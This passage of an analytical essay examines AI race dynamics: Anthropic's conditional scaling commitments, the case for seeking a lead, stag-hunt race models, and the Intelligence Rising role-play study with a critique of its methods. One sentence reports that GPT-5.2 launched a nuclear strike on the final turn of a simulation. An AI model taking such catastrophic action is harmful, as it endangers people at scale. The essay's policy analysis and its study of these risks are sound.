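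Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote in July that this situation hadn't yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It also said it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover, but rivals can't rely on this as they could on a promise.

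*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by someone at Anthropic who pushed for it, argues that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But it concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic replying on the forum LessWrong called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive", and argued that if Anthropic had meant the commitment to be conditional all along, it could have said so.

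The critic seems right about the size of the change, but a large change didn't necessarily make the world less safe. An unconditional pause would help if it gave rivals the confidence to slow down too, or if Anthropic's own model was the main danger. It would help much less if rivals continued and soon built something equally dangerous.

The new commitments have their own problems. Suppose Anthropic leads by eight months and considers a lead of under three months insignificant. It can then spend five months on safety before its promise lapses. If the work takes nine months, it may stop before finishing. The lead also has to be clear to Anthropic, so rivals can weaken its commitment just by hiding their progress.

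If every developer adopted the commitment for close races, it would be stable for all of them to be careful, but also for none of them to be, because each would be waiting for evidence about the others. One developer would have to take precautions first, without being committed to do so. Anthropic seems to recognise this, since it hopes that developers will make their safety work easy for others to verify. It also argues that it would be best for third parties to judge every leading developer's case for safety.

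### Does a lead make caution possible?

Anthropic's policy is based on the idea that a leader can be careful without falling behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the same idea in 2024 to argue that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead. In the passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The leader could "cash in" some of its lead by spending extra time on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

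The race models partly support this argument, since a leader far enough ahead can take full precautions without being overtaken. But seeking a lead also changes how others behave. Suppose the risk of disaster is 10% if a careful leader has a year to spare and 30% otherwise (all the figures here are invented). Suppose also that an all-out effort raises the chance of such a lead from 20% to 50%.

| | Risk without an all-out effort | Risk with one, before counting rivals' reactions |
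|---|---|---|
| The leader always spends its lead on safety | 26% | 20% |
| The leader does so half of the time | 28% | 25% |

In the first row, the effort lowers the risk by 6 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the haste it provokes raises the risk by less. In the second row, that margin is 3 points. The argument therefore depends on whether the leader would slow down and how strongly its rivals would respond.

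Rendall and colleagues doubt that the country leading the race would make sure superintelligence is aligned. They write that the Trump administration has shown little concern about this. They also object that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China not attacking while the United States pulls ahead, and on Washington then being able to pressure or disarm China without unacceptable losses.

The lead might also disappear. Lawfare points out that knowledge about AI leaks quickly to rivals, who copy it. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks supporters of racing what they would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China. If they stood by while China caught up, they would have run all the risks of a race for a temporary advantage. Aschenbrenner would use that time to secure an agreement, so the disagreement is about whether a lead makes an agreement easier to reach. *Against racing to AGI* argues that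 cooperation could bring most of the same benefits with much less risk.

Talk of a race can make one more likely. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If Chinese leaders hear that the United States is determined to win, they may decide they have to race too.

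This could happen more easily if winning looks more attractive. In Katzke and Futerman's stag hunt, a state needs very little trust in its rival to hold back, so only very alarming rhetoric would push it into racing. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would hold back only if it were more than 50% confident that its rival would too. Warnings that a rival is racing are therefore most dangerous when they come with claims that the winner will dominate the world, as they often do.

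Fear of losing can also make people accept more risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare the thinking in a future AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who see falling behind as unacceptable might tolerate a chance of 10% or more of losing control of AI. This attitude corresponds to very high enmity in the race models.

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between states more stable. Rendall and colleagues concede that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and reduce the misunderstandings that lead to war. But those benefits would require reliable AGI, and states would have to get through the race before they had it.

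### Acting out the race

Researchers can use role-play to study how a race to AGI might end, because they can't run a real one several times. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its AI research effort without knowing the others' choices, and it can also keep its own choices secret. The facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. Research eventually unlocks "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

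The designers gave each team its own victory conditions and set other conditions under which everyone loses. Governments could win by building up military power, cyber power or soft power, meaning influence without force. All players tried to accumulate researchers, computing power and data. The game isn't strictly zero-sum, because everyone can lose, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it implicitly zero-sum.

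Several teams often reached transformative AI on the final turn. Each then rolled separately to see whether its system was safe, and the game ended badly if any system failed. A tie was therefore more dangerous for everyone than a single winner, though it may look fair to the competitors. If each system has a 30% chance of being unsafe, the chance of a bad ending is 30% with one system, 51% with two and 66% with three.

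No team ever delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Yet many of the players knew about AI risk, and those playing companies spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was. The rules may partly explain why no team waited, because a team that waits on the last turn has no later turn in which to benefit from waiting. Similarly, GPT-5.2 had nothing to lose by launching a nuclear strike on the last turn of Payne's simulation.

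In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. This fits Katzke and Futerman's warning that a race could provoke an attack before anyone wins it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that a military build-up could be less destabilising than a cyber build-up, perhaps because rivals could see the military one.

Cooperation was difficult but possible. The best results usually came when governments recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict inspections. Some groups paused before they reached the most advanced AI, which often prevented a catastrophe, although nobody stopped at the end. Governments also found it easier to keep an agreement when they controlled their own companies through nationalisation or partnerships.

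The facilitators came to think that agreements also had to guarantee that each side could keep its own system of government. Otherwise, the side that was behind saw the leader's success as a threat to its own existence. In the race models' terms, such a guarantee lowers enmity by making losing less terrible.

Even agreements to slow down or develop the technology together often failed. In some games, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply or cheat, and made cheating harder if the teams had worked more on inspections. Usually, at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated.

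These games are better for finding out how a race could go wrong than for estimating how likely that is. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and rarely give exact counts for the patterns they describe. Because the game was designed so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, the racing in these games isn't independent evidence that real companies would race.

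The players tended to be young, well-educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, so they weren't typical decision-makers either. In at least 25 games, most of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to. So when Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the Chinese government took safety seriously, they are mostly describing how Westerners imagined it would behave.

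They also didn't test whether different victory conditions would have changed the players' behaviour. If some groups had played without a final turn, or with a reward for every team that ended the game safely, it would be easier to tell whether the players raced because AI makes racing attractive or because the rules of the game did.
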